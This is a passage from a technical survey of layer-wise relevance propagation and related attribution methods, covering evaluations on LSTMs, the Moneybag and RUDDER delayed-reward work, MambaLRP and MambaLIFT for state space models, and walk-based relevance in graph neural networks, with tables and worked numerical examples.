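This scale favors occlusion. Probability-based occlusion scores a word by how far the probability of the true class falls when the word is blanked out, which is almost what the test measures. Its score of 100 is therefore a reference value, but other methods could exceed it because occlusion tests words one at a time, while the experiment deletes up to three together.

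Signal-take-all comes close to this reference with far less computation. The standard deviations in the first column are as large as 16, so the differences among 97, 96 and 92 mean little. Signal-take-all is worse at finding words that count against the true class, reaching only about half the reference value. Plain gradient does worse than random at this task because its scores have no sign, so its lowest-scoring words tend to be unimportant.

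The results for the other product rules agree with the arithmetic test. When Arras and colleagues extended the deletions to five words, all three rules remained close to random. In an earlier deletion test by Ancona and colleagues, LRP did worse than occlusion and gradient × input on an LSTM. However, that version of LRP passed relevance through products by ordinary differentiation, which violates conservation, so the result is not evidence against signal-take-all.

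To test how context affects relevance scores, Arras and colleagues combined negations with positive words and kept 213 pairs that the classifier rated negative. For the negative class, signal-take-all gave the negation an average relevance of 2.5 and the positive word −1.4, as we would expect, although they had excluded negations that the classifier often failed to recognize.

### Hybrid documents and subject-verb agreement

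Deleting words produces broken sentences, and a network may respond oddly to them. In 2018, Poerner and colleagues designed two tests that leave sentences intact. Both use a pointing game, in which a method scores a hit if the word it ranks highest is in the right place.

In the hybrid-document test, sentences from different documents were shuffled and joined in groups of ten, and a network classified each group. An explanation method scored a hit if its top word came from a document of the predicted class. The documents were posts from 20 newsgroups and positive or negative Yelp reviews. A comparison test used newsgroup posts in which people had marked the relevant words.

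The agreement test uses networks that read the beginning of a sentence and predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the verb should agree with "link", not the nearer noun "editor". When the network predicted correctly, an explanation method scored a hit if it ranked the subject highest among the words. This part of the test covered about 1.4 million sentences.

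The table gives the percentage of hits for the LSTMs.

| Method | Newsgroups | Yelp | Human-marked words | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 79 | 91 | 74 | 86 |
| DeepLIFT | 78 | 94 | 70 | 85 |
| LIMSSE | 83 | 93 | 76 | 67 |
| Cell decomposition | 77 | 92 | 72 | 86 |
| Integrated gradients | 60 | 85 | 21 | 78 |
| Gradient × input | 59 | 81 | 14 | 73 |
| Occlusion, one word | 60 | 74 | 19 | 86 |
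| Random word | 22 | 70 | 6 | 27 |

DeepLIFT also treated the gates as fixed weights in these tests, so its results support the same approach. LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced in the same paper, runs the network on thousands of short excerpts from the text and fits a linear model to the outputs. It did best on newsgroup posts, but it did poorly on subject-verb agreement because its excerpts contain at most six words and can miss the link between a verb and a distant subject.

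Random choice already scores 70% on Yelp, because most sentences in a hybrid review can come from the predicted class. In the agreement test, random choice scores only 27%, but always choosing the word just before the verb scores 66%, so LRP's 86% is less impressive than it looks next to random choice.

LRP's advantage over gradient × input also depends on the network. On newsgroup posts, LRP scored 20 percentage points higher for the LSTM, but only 3 points higher for a GRU (82% against 79%). For a convolutional network with ReLUs, both methods scored 89%, as expected, since they are nearly equivalent there.

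The tests assume that the right words are in the expected places, which is only roughly true. A positive review can contain negative sentences, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a good clue that the verb is plural even though it isn't the subject. Human annotators can also leave out words that are useful to a network. LRP marked the surname Kolstad as relevant, but the human annotator did not. The name occurs 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network could easily learn to associate it with that topic.

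### Grammar in a larger language model

Poerner and colleagues assumed that the network used the subject and judged explanation methods on that basis. In a 2020 study of grammatical dependencies, Hao instead relied on LRP with signal-take-all to investigate whether a language model with two LSTM layers of 650 units used the subject. For the opening "The keys on the table", Hao explained the difference between the model's scores for "are" and "is". The explanation counted as a hit if the subject had the largest relevance in absolute value.

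| Example, ending in the predicted verb | Correct verb form (%) | Subject has the most relevance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The senators laugh | 100 | 65 |
| The mechanic said the manager laughs | 96 | 55 |
| The customer that hates the dancer laughs | 87 | 46 |
| The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs | 84 | 32 |
| The officers that the parents hate laugh | 69 | 16 |
| The farmers smile and swim | 99 | 25 |

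The two percentages had a correlation of 0.65 across all ten of the study's sentence patterns. Hao concludes that the model usually matches verbs with their subjects and does not depend on accidental word statistics. The last row fits this conclusion better than it appears to, because the model can take the plural number from "smile". In such sentences, the first verb and the word "and" received much of the relevance.

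The first row is harder to explain. Before the verb, the model has read only "The senators", so choosing one of the two words at random would find the subject half the time. The model always predicted the right verb form, but "The" received more relevance than the noun in about a third of cases. "The" is the same for singular and plural nouns. Hao suggests that determiners adjust the strength of the noun's contribution. But this network is far larger than the one-cell LSTMs of the arithmetic test, and signal-take-all is less reliable with more cells. The relevance of "The" could reflect the model's computation or an error of the method, and this experiment doesn't show which.

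### Networks built by hand

Building a network whose computation is already clear can avoid this ambiguity. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of several LSTMs by hand and applied five methods to them: LRP with signal-take-all, gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion. Every method gave misleading heatmaps for at least some of the networks.

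One network decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. Its single cell adds a fixed amount for each a and subtracts the same amount for each b. Every letter in "aabbb" affects the count. But LRP gave relevance only to the last b, because the cell state is zero after "aabb" and LRP-ε passes no relevance back to a zero state.

The stabilizer is at least partly responsible. Without it, as in the earlier derivation for a single cell, each letter's relevance is proportional to what that letter added to the memory, even if the total passes close to zero. Hao set the stabilizer to ε = 0.001 and varied how close the cell state came to zero. When the state came within about 0.009 of zero on average, 0.2% of the strings had blank scores up to that point, compared with 99.8% when it came within about 0.000003.

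Another task was to detect whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an a followed at any distance by a b. Hao built two networks that always answer correctly. One counts letters and pairs, and the other imitates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads. In a deletion test on 100 strings, Hao repeatedly removed the letter with the highest relevance until no such pair remained.

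| Method | Letters removed, counting network (%) | Letters removed, automaton network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 43 | 43 |
| Integrated gradients | 48 | 95 |
| Occlusion | 62 | 53 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 64 | 96 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 96 |
| Random | 96 | 96 |

Lower figures are better. LRP was useful for the counting network but no better than random for the automaton, where it assigned relevance only to the last letter. Removing a letter always leaves a valid string in this task, so invalid inputs cannot explain the result. A trained LSTM may use either strategy, and we cannot tell which from its accuracy.

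### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has done little to update these results, because it tends to cover either recurrent networks or LRP, but not both. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six methods, none of them LRP, on hospital records, using a recurrent network called StageNet, a version of StageNet with added attention, and a Transformer. They found that integrated gradients outperformed DeepLIFT in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and they recommend integrated gradients for models without attention. DeepLIFT did worse than random in three combinations, all involving attention. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026) also omits LRP. It uses heatmaps to compare integrated gradients with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, on an LSTM.

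LRP did best in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which ranked genes by relevance and measured the effect of masking them. But the same kind of test had been used to select LRP's propagation rules, and the models were Transformers, so the result provides no evidence about LSTM gates.

The name LRP can also refer to quite different calculations. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) calls its rule for an LSTM LRP-0, but divides relevance according to the absolute size of the input weights. The formula does not include the input values or gates, so a feature can receive relevance even when its value is zero. Results from such a rule are not evidence for or against signal-take-all.

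Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution*, address the problem that deletion tests give a model unfamiliar inputs. They train one model normally and calculate the explanations from it. They train a second model of the same design on sequences with randomly masked entries, then measure how its predictions change when they mask the entries that the explanations rank highest. Because the second model was trained on masked sequences, a drop in its output is less likely to be a reaction to the mask itself. However, the two models may rely on different entries. The benchmark covers ten methods on convolutional networks and Transformers, but does not include LRP or LSTMs.

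## What is lost when gates receive no relevance

Signal-take-all did well in most of the tests on LSTMs, but it gives no relevance to an input that affects the output only by opening a gate for later inputs. The later inputs receive all the relevance instead. The relevance scores still add up to the output, so checking conservation does not reveal the omission.

### The Moneybag experiment

Arras and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple game. An agent moves left or right along a line, where it can collect coins and a bag called the Moneybag. Coins count only if the agent already has the bag, and the whole reward comes at the end of the game. At each step, an LSTM receives four binary inputs, one each for the bag, a coin, a move left and a move right. It learns to predict the final reward from the complete sequence.

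This experiment used a simplified LSTM without forget gates or output gates. Its cell inputs depended only on the current step, and its input gates depended only on the cells' previous outputs. The network learned to store the fact that the agent had the bag, and to use it to open the input gate of a cell that counted coins.

Arras and colleagues then applied LRP to a game in which the agent found the bag. Signal-take-all gave relevance to the coins but none to the bag. The proportional rule and the equal split gave relevance to both, and also to the moves that led to the bag. These two rules lost a little relevance, mainly at the input gate of the first step. No cell has produced an output before that step, so the gate's value comes entirely from its bias, which absorbs the relevance it receives.

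The experiment covered one game with the bag and one without, and it did not test whether an agent would learn better from these scores. It therefore shows that signal-take-all can miss a decisive event, but not how often it does.

For example, suppose the coin-counting cell has an input gate of σ(−2.2 + 4.4·bag), where "bag" is 1 if the network has stored that the agent found the bag and 0 if not. The gate is about 0.9 with the bag and 0.1 without it. After finding the bag, the agent collects two coins, each of which gives the cell an input of 1. The score is the final cell state, 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8.

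| | Stored bag | First coin | Second coin | Gate bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Equal split | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.9 | 1.8 |
| Fall in score if removed | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | | |

Removing the bag would lower the score from 1.8 to 0.2, yet signal-take-all assigns the bag no relevance. The equal split assigns 0.45 to the gate at each coin. The bag contributed 4.4 to the gate's sum of 2.2, so it receives twice the gate's relevance, or 0.9, and the negative bias receives −0.45. The equal split therefore does give the bag relevance, but the amount depends on how the gate's weighted sum divides between the bag and the bias.

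### Why the same rules failed on standard LSTMs

The proportional rule and the equal split did badly on standard LSTMs, where every gate takes the current input and can pass relevance to distractors. In the Moneybag network, relevance that enters a gate can only go to what the network stored earlier. The network also has no forget gates, so a coin's relevance passes through a single product, no matter how long ago the agent collected the coin.

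The simplified design also puts signal-take-all at a disadvantage, because it lets cells influence one another only through their gates. Signal-take-all gives gates no relevance, so it cannot pass any from the coin counter to the cell that stored the bag. In a standard LSTM, the stored bag could also influence the coin counter through the counter's cell input, and signal-take-all would pass relevance back along that path.

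The best rule therefore depends on what the network has learned to store and how it uses that information. If the gates only let content through, signal-take-all is a good choice. If a gate depends on a stored fact that matters to the prediction, the gate should receive a share of the relevance. The architecture alone does not determine the best rule, because a standard LSTM can learn to use its gates either way. That may be why signal-take-all did worse on arithmetic in larger LSTMs. One way to check an explanation is to remove inputs that received little relevance. If the prediction changes a lot, the explanation may have missed an effect through a gate.

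### RUDDER and delayed rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Often the reward comes only at the end, as in the Moneybag game, and the agent has to work out which of its many actions earned it. Standard methods do this by estimating the future reward expected after each action, which can be very slow when the delay is long.

RUDDER, which several of the same researchers developed, moves the reward to the actions that led to it. It trains an LSTM to predict a game's total reward, divides that total among the steps according to their contributions, and gives the agent each share at the corresponding step. *RUDDER* proves that the best strategies stay the same because each game's total reward does. Ideally, each action receives the change in expected total reward that it caused. The expected future reward is then zero, so the agent can learn an action's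 value by averaging its immediate rewards.

RUDDER considers three ways of measuring contributions: LRP, integrated gradients, and differences between consecutive predictions. With LRP and integrated gradients, a step's score can depend on what happened later in the game, which may make the redistributed rewards noisy. The paper prefers prediction differences and uses them in all its main experiments. The LSTM predicts the final reward after every step, and each step receives the change in the prediction. RUDDER's results are therefore not evidence for LRP, even though the paper derives LRP rules for its LSTMs.

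Taking differences between predictions avoids the problem of gates because it uses only the network's predictions. If an agent usually collects two coins after finding the bag, an accurate prediction rises by about two coins' worth as soon as the agent finds the bag. When the coins arrive as expected, they receive little extra credit. LRP instead divides the final prediction among everything that contributed to it, so it would normally give relevance to those coins too.

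RUDDER also has to prevent later inputs from receiving credit for earlier actions. If the final state of a game shows everything the agent has collected, the LSTM can predict the reward from that state alone, without using the actions that led to it. RUDDER therefore gives the LSTM the changes between consecutive states. For Atari games, the LSTM receives the current video frame and its difference from the previous frame.

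On three artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned significantly faster than the methods it was compared with. On 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, sped up learning in 32 and slowed it in 20. Final scores were higher in 29 games and lower in 23. The gains were clearest in games with long delays, such as Bowling, where RUDDER moved the reward from the end of the game to the actions that steered the ball.

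### Redesigning the cell

We can change the LSTM to make it easier to explain, instead of looking for a better rule. Arras and colleagues describe a series of simplified cells, most of which also appear in *RUDDER*. Each change makes the relevance easier to follow but limits what the cell can do.

| Change | Benefit for LRP | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the forget gate at 1 | Relevance does not fade with distance | The cell cannot discard anything |
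| Make every cell input positive | Contributions to the memory cannot cancel | The memory can only grow |
| Compute the cell input from the current step alone | Relevance for new content goes straight to the current input | Cells influence one another only through gates |
| Disconnect the gates from the current input | An input receives relevance only through the content it adds | A gate cannot react to an event until the next step |
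| Remove the output gate | Later inputs cannot hide or reveal stored content | The cell cannot hold back its output |
| Remove the input gate as well | No products remain | The final memory does not depend on the order of the inputs |

The network in the Moneybag experiment had all of these changes except the last.

To keep cell inputs positive, the researchers replace tanh with a sigmoid multiplied by 2, 3 or 4. This function is never exactly zero, so the memory grows a little even at steps with no input. To limit this drift, they initialize the cell input's bias to between −1 and −5. With a multiplier of 2 and a bias of −3, a step with no input still adds 0.095 if the input gate is fully open, or 9.5 over 100 steps. If the input gate also has a bias of −3 and receives nothing else, the total falls to about 0.45. These cells also cannot subtract, so evidence against a prediction needs a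 separate cell, which the output layer can give a negative weight.

Removing every gate solves the problem of products, but leaves a cell that only adds up its inputs:

cₙ = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ

Each term in the cell's memory depends only on the input at its own time step. Collecting a coin before the bag therefore gives the same final memory as collecting it afterward, so the cell cannot learn the Moneybag game from the inputs described above. Arras and colleagues argue that a network without gates can still solve sequential problems if its cells learn different biases and specialize in different time steps. But each cell uses the same bias at every step, so this works only if the inputs indicate the time, at least when the network makes its prediction from the final memory.

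The researchers expect their simplified LSTMs to solve the same problems as standard LSTMs, although the simplified ones may need more memory cells. The researchers did not compare the accuracy of the two designs. RUDDER solved its artificial tasks without forget gates or output gates, but the researchers designed those tasks to be simple.

Networks whose gates are disconnected from the input also need a gate rule. *RUDDER* warns that using gates without giving them relevance "may lead to inconsistencies", and the Moneybag network is an example.

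### Mamba and its changing parameters

Newer recurrent models face a similar problem. A state space model has a memory, or state, that it updates with a linear equation. In a selective state space model, the coefficients of this equation depend on the input. The best-known example is Mamba, a language model architecture that Gu and Dao introduced in 2023. In simplified notation, it computes

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

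yₜ = Cₜhₜ

where xₜ is the input to the layer at step t, hₜ is the state and yₜ is the output. Aₜ controls how much of the old state remains, Bₜ how much of the new input enters, and Cₜ how the model reads the state. They do much the same work as the forget, input and output gates of an LSTM, but they depend only on the layer's current input and not on its previous state.

*MambaLRP* extends LRP to this architecture, starting from gradient × input. Besides biases and the usual normalization layers, it identifies three operations where the relevance going in differs from the relevance coming out.

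1. The SiLU activation function, x·σ(x), is a product of the input and its own sigmoid. At x = 2 its value is 1.76, but gradient × input assigns 2.18 to x, because the derivative also includes the change in the sigmoid. MambaLRP treats σ(x) as a constant, so relevance passes through unchanged.
2. In the state update, xₜ appears both directly and through the parameters. Suppose the old state is 3, A is fixed at 0.5, x is 2 and B is 0.5x. The new state is 0.5·3 + 1·2 = 3.5. Gradient × input gives the old state 1.5 and x a score of 4, for a total of 5.5. If we treat B as a constant 1, x gets 2 and the total is 3.5 again. MambaLRP does this with A, B and C at every step.
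3. Each Mamba block multiplies the output of the state space model by a separate gate. MambaLRP uses the equal split here, to avoid counting the product twice.

The second rule makes the update an ordinary weighted sum for the input being explained, so LRP-0 can divide relevance among its terms. After these changes, gradient × input gives all the scores in one backward pass.

MambaLRP assigns no relevance to the parameters of the state space model, just as signal-take-all assigns none to LSTM gates. But it splits relevance equally between the gate at the end of the block and the signal that gate multiplies.

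### How MambaLRP performed

*MambaLRP* tests the method on language models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on Vision Mamba, a version of Mamba for images. The test removes inputs in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measures the area between the two curves of the model's score. A larger area means the explanation better separates important inputs from unimportant ones.

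On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, MambaLRP scored 4.72. The best competing method, which treats Mamba's computation as a form of attention, scored 2.68, and gradient × input scored −0.02. On movie reviews, with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, MambaLRP scored 1.25, compared with 0.96 for a simpler form of LRP without the three rules. The paper also reports tests in which one rule was removed or changed.

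| Version of MambaLRP | Movie reviews | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 1.98 | 4.72 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.94 | 4.62 |
| Without the block gate rule | 1.72 | 4.02 |
| Block gate treated as a constant | 1.58 | 3.59 |
| Without constant A, B and C | 0.58 | 0.14 |

Treating A, B and C as constants has by far the largest effect, but the alternative in this comparison was gradient × input, which counts some contributions more than once. The result is a good reason to avoid double counting. It does not show that the parameters should receive no relevance, because the paper did not test a rule that gives them a share while conserving total relevance.

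For Mamba's block gate, splitting relevance equally worked better than giving the gate no relevance, the opposite of the result on standard LSTMs. *MambaLRP* suggests that the equal split stays closer to the direction of the gradient. Also, an LSTM gate lies between 0 and 1, but Mamba's block gate is the output of a SiLU, which can be negative or much larger than 1, so it may carry content of its own.

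MambaLRP did less well in a separate test. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) trained small Mamba models to repeat a string of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that the source of each copied token was known, and checked whether explanations pointed to that source. On a scale where random scores get 0.5 and perfect ones get 1, MambaLRP scored 0.40, while the other methods scored between 0.83 and 0.88. This test used explanations from the layer where the model learned to copy, whereas MambaLRP's own tests used scores for the whole model.

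Holding parameters constant probably did not cause this failure, because LaTIM, Pitorro and Treviso's method, also holds A, B, C and the block gate fixed. LaTIM splits a layer's output into one part for each earlier token. MambaLRP did better on translation, where the researchers compared relevance with word alignments. On German–English sentences with reference alignments, MambaLRP's error rate was 0.47 for the larger model, compared with 0.69 for the version of LaTIM that also combines all layers. LaTIM reached 0.44 when it used only the best layer.

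The SiLU function makes LaTIM's decomposition approximate, so Pitorro and Treviso also tried removing it from the model. This is a modern counterpart to the redesigned LSTM cells, and here the researchers measured the loss in translation quality. After further training, a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters scored 83.3 for translation quality without SiLU and 83.6 with it. Removing SiLU made the decomposition exact but left the alignment error at 0.46. They expect LaTIM to extend to other recurrent language models, including mLSTM, a cell in the newer xLSTM architecture, but they tested only Mamba. They also note that MambaLRP is defined only for the first version of Mamba.

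*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared MambaLRP's heatmaps for Vision Mamba with recordings of where people looked. On natural images, the two covered nearly the same areas, but their intensities were almost uncorrelated. This doesn't tell us whether the heatmaps are faithful, because the model may use different parts of an image than people do.

### Influence through the parameters

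Treating A, B and C as constants leaves out part of the input's influence, but the effect differs among the three. Bₜ depends on the same layer input as the xₜ it multiplies, so giving all the product's relevance to xₜ usually keeps that relevance at the right position in the sequence, although it may go to the wrong feature.

The loss is more serious for Aₜ and Cₜ, because they let the current token control what happens to earlier ones. Suppose the state holds 3 from earlier words, and the word "but" lowers A from 0.9 to 0.1. The state then keeps 0.3 instead of 2.7. MambaLRP gives the earlier words relevance for the remaining 0.3, and gives "but" none for removing the other 2.4. The word can still receive relevance for its own content or through the block gate.

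Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, give the parameters a share of their own. Their method explains VMamba, another image model, and builds on DeepLIFT, so it compares the image with a reference image. For a product of a gate g and a signal s, let g⁰ and s⁰ be the values for the reference, and Δg and Δs the changes from them. The shares are:

gate: s⁰·Δg + ½·Δg·Δs

signal: g⁰·Δs + ½·Δg·Δs

The shares assigned to the gate and the signal add up to the change in the product. If the signal is zero for the reference and the gate has the same value for both images, the signal gets the whole change, as in signal-take-all. If both are zero for the reference, each gets half. The two LSTM rules therefore correspond to comparisons with different references.

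In our Moneybag example, we can use a game with no bag and no coins as the reference. At each coin, the gate changes from 0.1 to 0.9 and the signal from 0 to 1, so the gate's share is 0.4 and the coin's is 0.5. Only the bag changed the gate, so the bag receives the gate's share from both coins, which is 0.8, and the coins receive 0.5 each. The scores add up to 1.8, and the bias receives nothing because it is the same in both games.

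MambaLIFT applies this idea to all of VMamba's products, including one with three factors, and divides their joint effect equally among them. In a VMamba model with 14 blocks, the parameters had negative relevance on average in nine blocks, while the content they acted on had positive relevance in all 14. Treating the parameters as constants would hide this difference.

In deletion tests on 1,000 images, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and MambaLRP 3.88 on the smaller of two VMamba models, and 3.81 and 3.72 on the larger. These tests replaced pixels with the average color. When Kakati and Puhan used blurred pixels instead, the difference almost disappeared. The methods also differ in ways unrelated to the parameters, such as the use of reference images, so MambaLIFT's small advantage may have another cause. MambaLIFT was much slower, taking about 3 seconds per image on the smaller model compared with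 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP.

Including the parameters brings back the problem of choosing a reference. Explanations that used a black image and an image of the average color as references ranked pixels very differently (correlation 0.11), although both sets of scores added up correctly.

Kakati and Puhan also checked whether the parameters' relevance matched their effect on the model. They reset the parameters of one block at a time to their reference values and recorded how far the score fell. The correlation between relevance and the fall in score was between −0.12 and −0.01, depending on the reference. For the content entering the state, it was between 0.29 and 0.39. When the image differed only very slightly from the reference, relevance and effect agreed to within about 0.1%, so the mismatch comes from larger changes, where the parts of the network interact. MambaLIFT gives the parameters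 relevance that MambaLRP leaves out, but the size of that relevance barely predicts how far the score falls when the parameters are reset.

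## How a graph network's output is divided among walks

Even the simplest graph networks, which have no gates, multiply parts of their input together, because the graph's connections enter the calculation at every layer. With an LSTM, LRP needs a rule for dividing each product between its factors. GNN-LRP needs no such rule because it assigns the whole product to the sequence of nodes that the information passed through.

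### The equations of a graph network

Every node starts with a list of numbers, its features. Each layer then updates all the nodes in two steps:

z(K) = Σ λ(J,K) · h(J) (aggregate)

h′(K) = C(z(K)) (combine)

h(J) holds the current features of node J, and λ(J,K) is the strength of the connection from J to K, or zero if there is none. The sum over all nodes J therefore collects the features of node K's neighbors. Most networks also connect each node to itself, so that it keeps some of its own information. The combine function C is a small neural network, the same for every node, that turns the sum into new features. After the last layer, a readout function, often a sum or average over the nodes, produces the output.

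The combine step is a single layer of weights followed by a ReLU in a graph convolutional network (GCN), but has several layers in a graph isomorphism network (GIN).

Suppose a graph has two nodes, A and B, each with a single feature, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. Each node is connected to itself and to the other, and all connection strengths and weights are 1. The first layer gives both nodes 1 + 2 = 3, the second gives both 3 + 3 = 6, and the readout adds the two 6s to get an output of 12.

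### Scores for nodes

Drawing a separate copy of the nodes for each layer turns a graph network into a feed-forward network, and ordinary LRP can then treat the connection strengths as fixed weights. In the example, the output's relevance is 12, and LRP assigns 6 to each node at the second layer and again at the first. Each first-layer node received 1 from A and 2 from B, so it passes 2 back to A and 4 back to B. The node scores are therefore 4 for A and 8 for B.

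Several groups worked on node scores in 2019. Xie and Lu, in *Interpreting and Understanding Graph Convolutional Neural Network using Gradient-based Attribution Method*, pointed out that a node can influence its own final state through a neighbor as well as directly. They listed all the active paths from each node to the output and added up the paths' contributions. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted several methods from image classifiers. One of them, excitation backpropagation, passes shares backward only along positive weights. Its formula has the same form as LRP's z+ rule, though Pope and colleagues do not call it LRP.

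Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, applied LRP-ε to a toy problem in which sick people infect their contacts. To explain why one person became infected, LRP assigned positive relevance to a sick neighbor and to the feature that marked the contact as physical rather than virtual. It ignored another neighbor because the network's max pooling passes on only the largest message. They also noticed that a connection without features of its own receives no relevance, even though its presence matters. They suggested collecting relevance at every layer so that the intermediate steps could show the importance of connections.

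Schwarzenberg, Hübner and colleagues (2019), in *Layerwise Relevance Visualization in Convolutional Text Graph Classifiers*, did much the same for a GCN that sorted sentences from medical abstracts by their role, such as "method" or "result". The nodes were words, connected by grammatical links. They treated the links as part of the model because links counted as input would also have to receive relevance, which would make conservation hard to satisfy. They used the z+ rule and moved the ReLU ahead of the aggregate step so that the rule was never applied to negative activations.

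One analysis recorded how much relevance each word held at each layer and how much each link carried between layers. In one sentence, "patients" contributed more after the network merged it with "total", a change that would not have been visible in a single heatmap of the input. Deleting the most relevant links first reduced accuracy much faster than deleting the least relevant first.

Node-level LRP remains in use. *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (2020) applies the z+ rule to a GIN by treating the graph and its self-connections as an ordinary layer of weights. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) uses LRP-ε on a network that processes a node's own features and its neighbors' messages in separate branches. It divides relevance between the branches according to their contributions.

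But we cannot tell from a node's score whether the node matters by itself or through its neighbors. If we cut the link between A and B and raise both self-connections to 2, A contributes 1·2·2 = 4 and B contributes 2·2·2 = 8. The output and the node scores stay the same, although the nodes no longer interact.

| | Linked nodes | Separate nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Node scores for A and B | 4 and 8 | 4 and 8 |
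| Relevance of walks that stay on A | 1 | 4 |
| Relevance of walks that stay on B | 2 | 8 |
| Relevance of walks that use both nodes | 9 | 0 |
| Output after deleting B | 1 | 4 |

Deleting B lowers the output by 11 in the linked graph and by 8 in the other, so B's node score of 8 matches only the second decrease.

### The output as a polynomial in the connections

Thomas Schnake and six colleagues developed GNN-LRP in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*. They treat the connections as the true input, and ask how the output depends on them. In the linked graph, let a and b be the strengths of the self-connections of A and B, and c the strength of the link between them. Working through the two layers with these symbols gives

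f = a² + 2b² + 3ac + 3bc + 3c²

At a = b = c = 1, this equals 12. Each of the two layers multiplies by a connection strength, so every term contains two of them. A network with T layers gives terms with T strengths.

Gradient × input counts every term twice here, assigning 5 to a, 7 to b and 12 to c, for a total of 24. Schnake and colleagues instead use a Taylor expansion whose order equals the number of layers. It gives relevance to bags of edges, which are collections of T connections where the order does not matter and a connection can appear more than once. For a bag containing the connections λ₁ to λ_T, the relevance is

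R = (1/α!) · ∂ᵀf / (∂λ₁ … ∂λ_T) · λ₁ · … · λ_T

The factor α! corrects for repetition. It is 2 if one connection appears twice in the bag and 1 if no connection repeats. The formula recovers the terms of the polynomial. For example, the second derivative for the bag that contains the link c twice is 6, so the relevance is 6/2 = 3, the value of the term 3c².

A Taylor expansion normally has terms of other orders too. To remove them, Schnake and colleagues choose a reference graph in which every connection is multiplied by a small positive number s. In our example, with s = 0.1, the constant term is 0.12, the first-order terms total 2.16 and the second-order terms total 9.72, which add up to the output of 12. As s approaches zero, the constant and first-order terms disappear and the second-order terms account for the whole output.

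This works under two conditions on the combine and readout functions:

- They are piecewise linear, which means that they consist of linear pieces, as a ReLU does. The output is then a polynomial within each region of inputs, and it has no terms of order higher than T.
- They are positively homogeneous, which means that multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Halving every connection in a two-layer network then divides the output by exactly four.

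Under the second condition, shrinking the graph never switches a ReLU on or off, so the reference graph stays in the same region as the actual one. The expansion requires this, and Sixt and Landgraf found that the root points of deep Taylor decomposition often violate the same requirement.

Biases break the second condition. If we add a bias of −1 to each first-layer node, both nodes drop to 2 and the output drops to 8. The derivatives do not change, so the relevance of the bags still totals 12. A nonlinear readout can also cause problems. One network in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* predicts a molecule's dipole moment, which measures how unevenly its charge is distributed, as the length of a vector. Length is a nonlinear function of the vector, so Schnake and colleagues fixed the vector's direction at its predicted value and explained the component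 along that direction. This component is linear and equals the length for the molecule in question.

### From bags of edges to walks

A walk lists one node per layer, starting with the input features, so unlike a bag, it records the order in which the network used its connections. Our example has eight walks. Each walk's relevance equals the feature of its starting node because every strength is 1.

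| Bag of edges | Relevance | Walks in the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Self-connection of A, twice | 1 | A→A→A (1) |
| Self-connection of B, twice | 2 | B→B→B (2) |
| Self-connection of A and the link | 3 | A→A→B (1), B→A→A (2) |
| Self-connection of B and the link | 3 | A→B→B (1), B→B→A (2) |
| The link, twice | 3 | A→B→A (1), B→A→B (2) |

Adding the relevances of the walks in a bag gives the bag's relevance, and adding those of the walks that start at a node gives that node's score. Neither the bag relevances nor the node scores determine the relevance of each walk.

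The scores of the walks that use the link add up to 9, and cutting the link lowers the output by 9, from 12 to 3. Scores for single links in single layers do not add up this way. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a linear graph network, a link's gradient score in one layer equals the drop in output when we remove the link from that layer only. In our example, the link scores 6 in each layer. These scores total 12 instead of 9 because the walks A→B→A and B→A→B cross the link in both layers and are counted twice. With ReLUs, even the result for one layer can fail, because removing a link may switch neurons on or off.

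Computing the relevance from the formula for bags would require T-th-order derivatives, which is impractical for a deep network. Schnake and colleagues show that a sequence of first-order steps gives the same result if we treat each layer's copy of the graph as a separate input. For a walk whose last three nodes are K, L and M, the first two steps are

R(L,M) = ∂f/∂λ(L,M) · λ(L,M)

R(K,L,M) = ∂R(L,M)/∂λ(K,L) · λ(K,L)

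The first derivative uses the last layer's connection, the second uses the connection one layer below, and so on down to the first layer. In the example, the last step from B to A carries the first-layer value of B, so R(B,A) = 3. That 3 is the sum of 1 from A and 2 from B, so R(A,B,A) = 1 and R(B,B,A) = 2.

Schnake and colleagues call this method GNN-GI because it applies gradient × input repeatedly. The score equals the product of the derivatives along the path, multiplied by the input feature. The method is exact under the two conditions, but it has the same problems with biases and noise as gradient × input.

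### Replacing the gradient with LRP

GNN-LRP keeps the sequence of steps but uses an LRP rule for each one. For a GCN, the rule is

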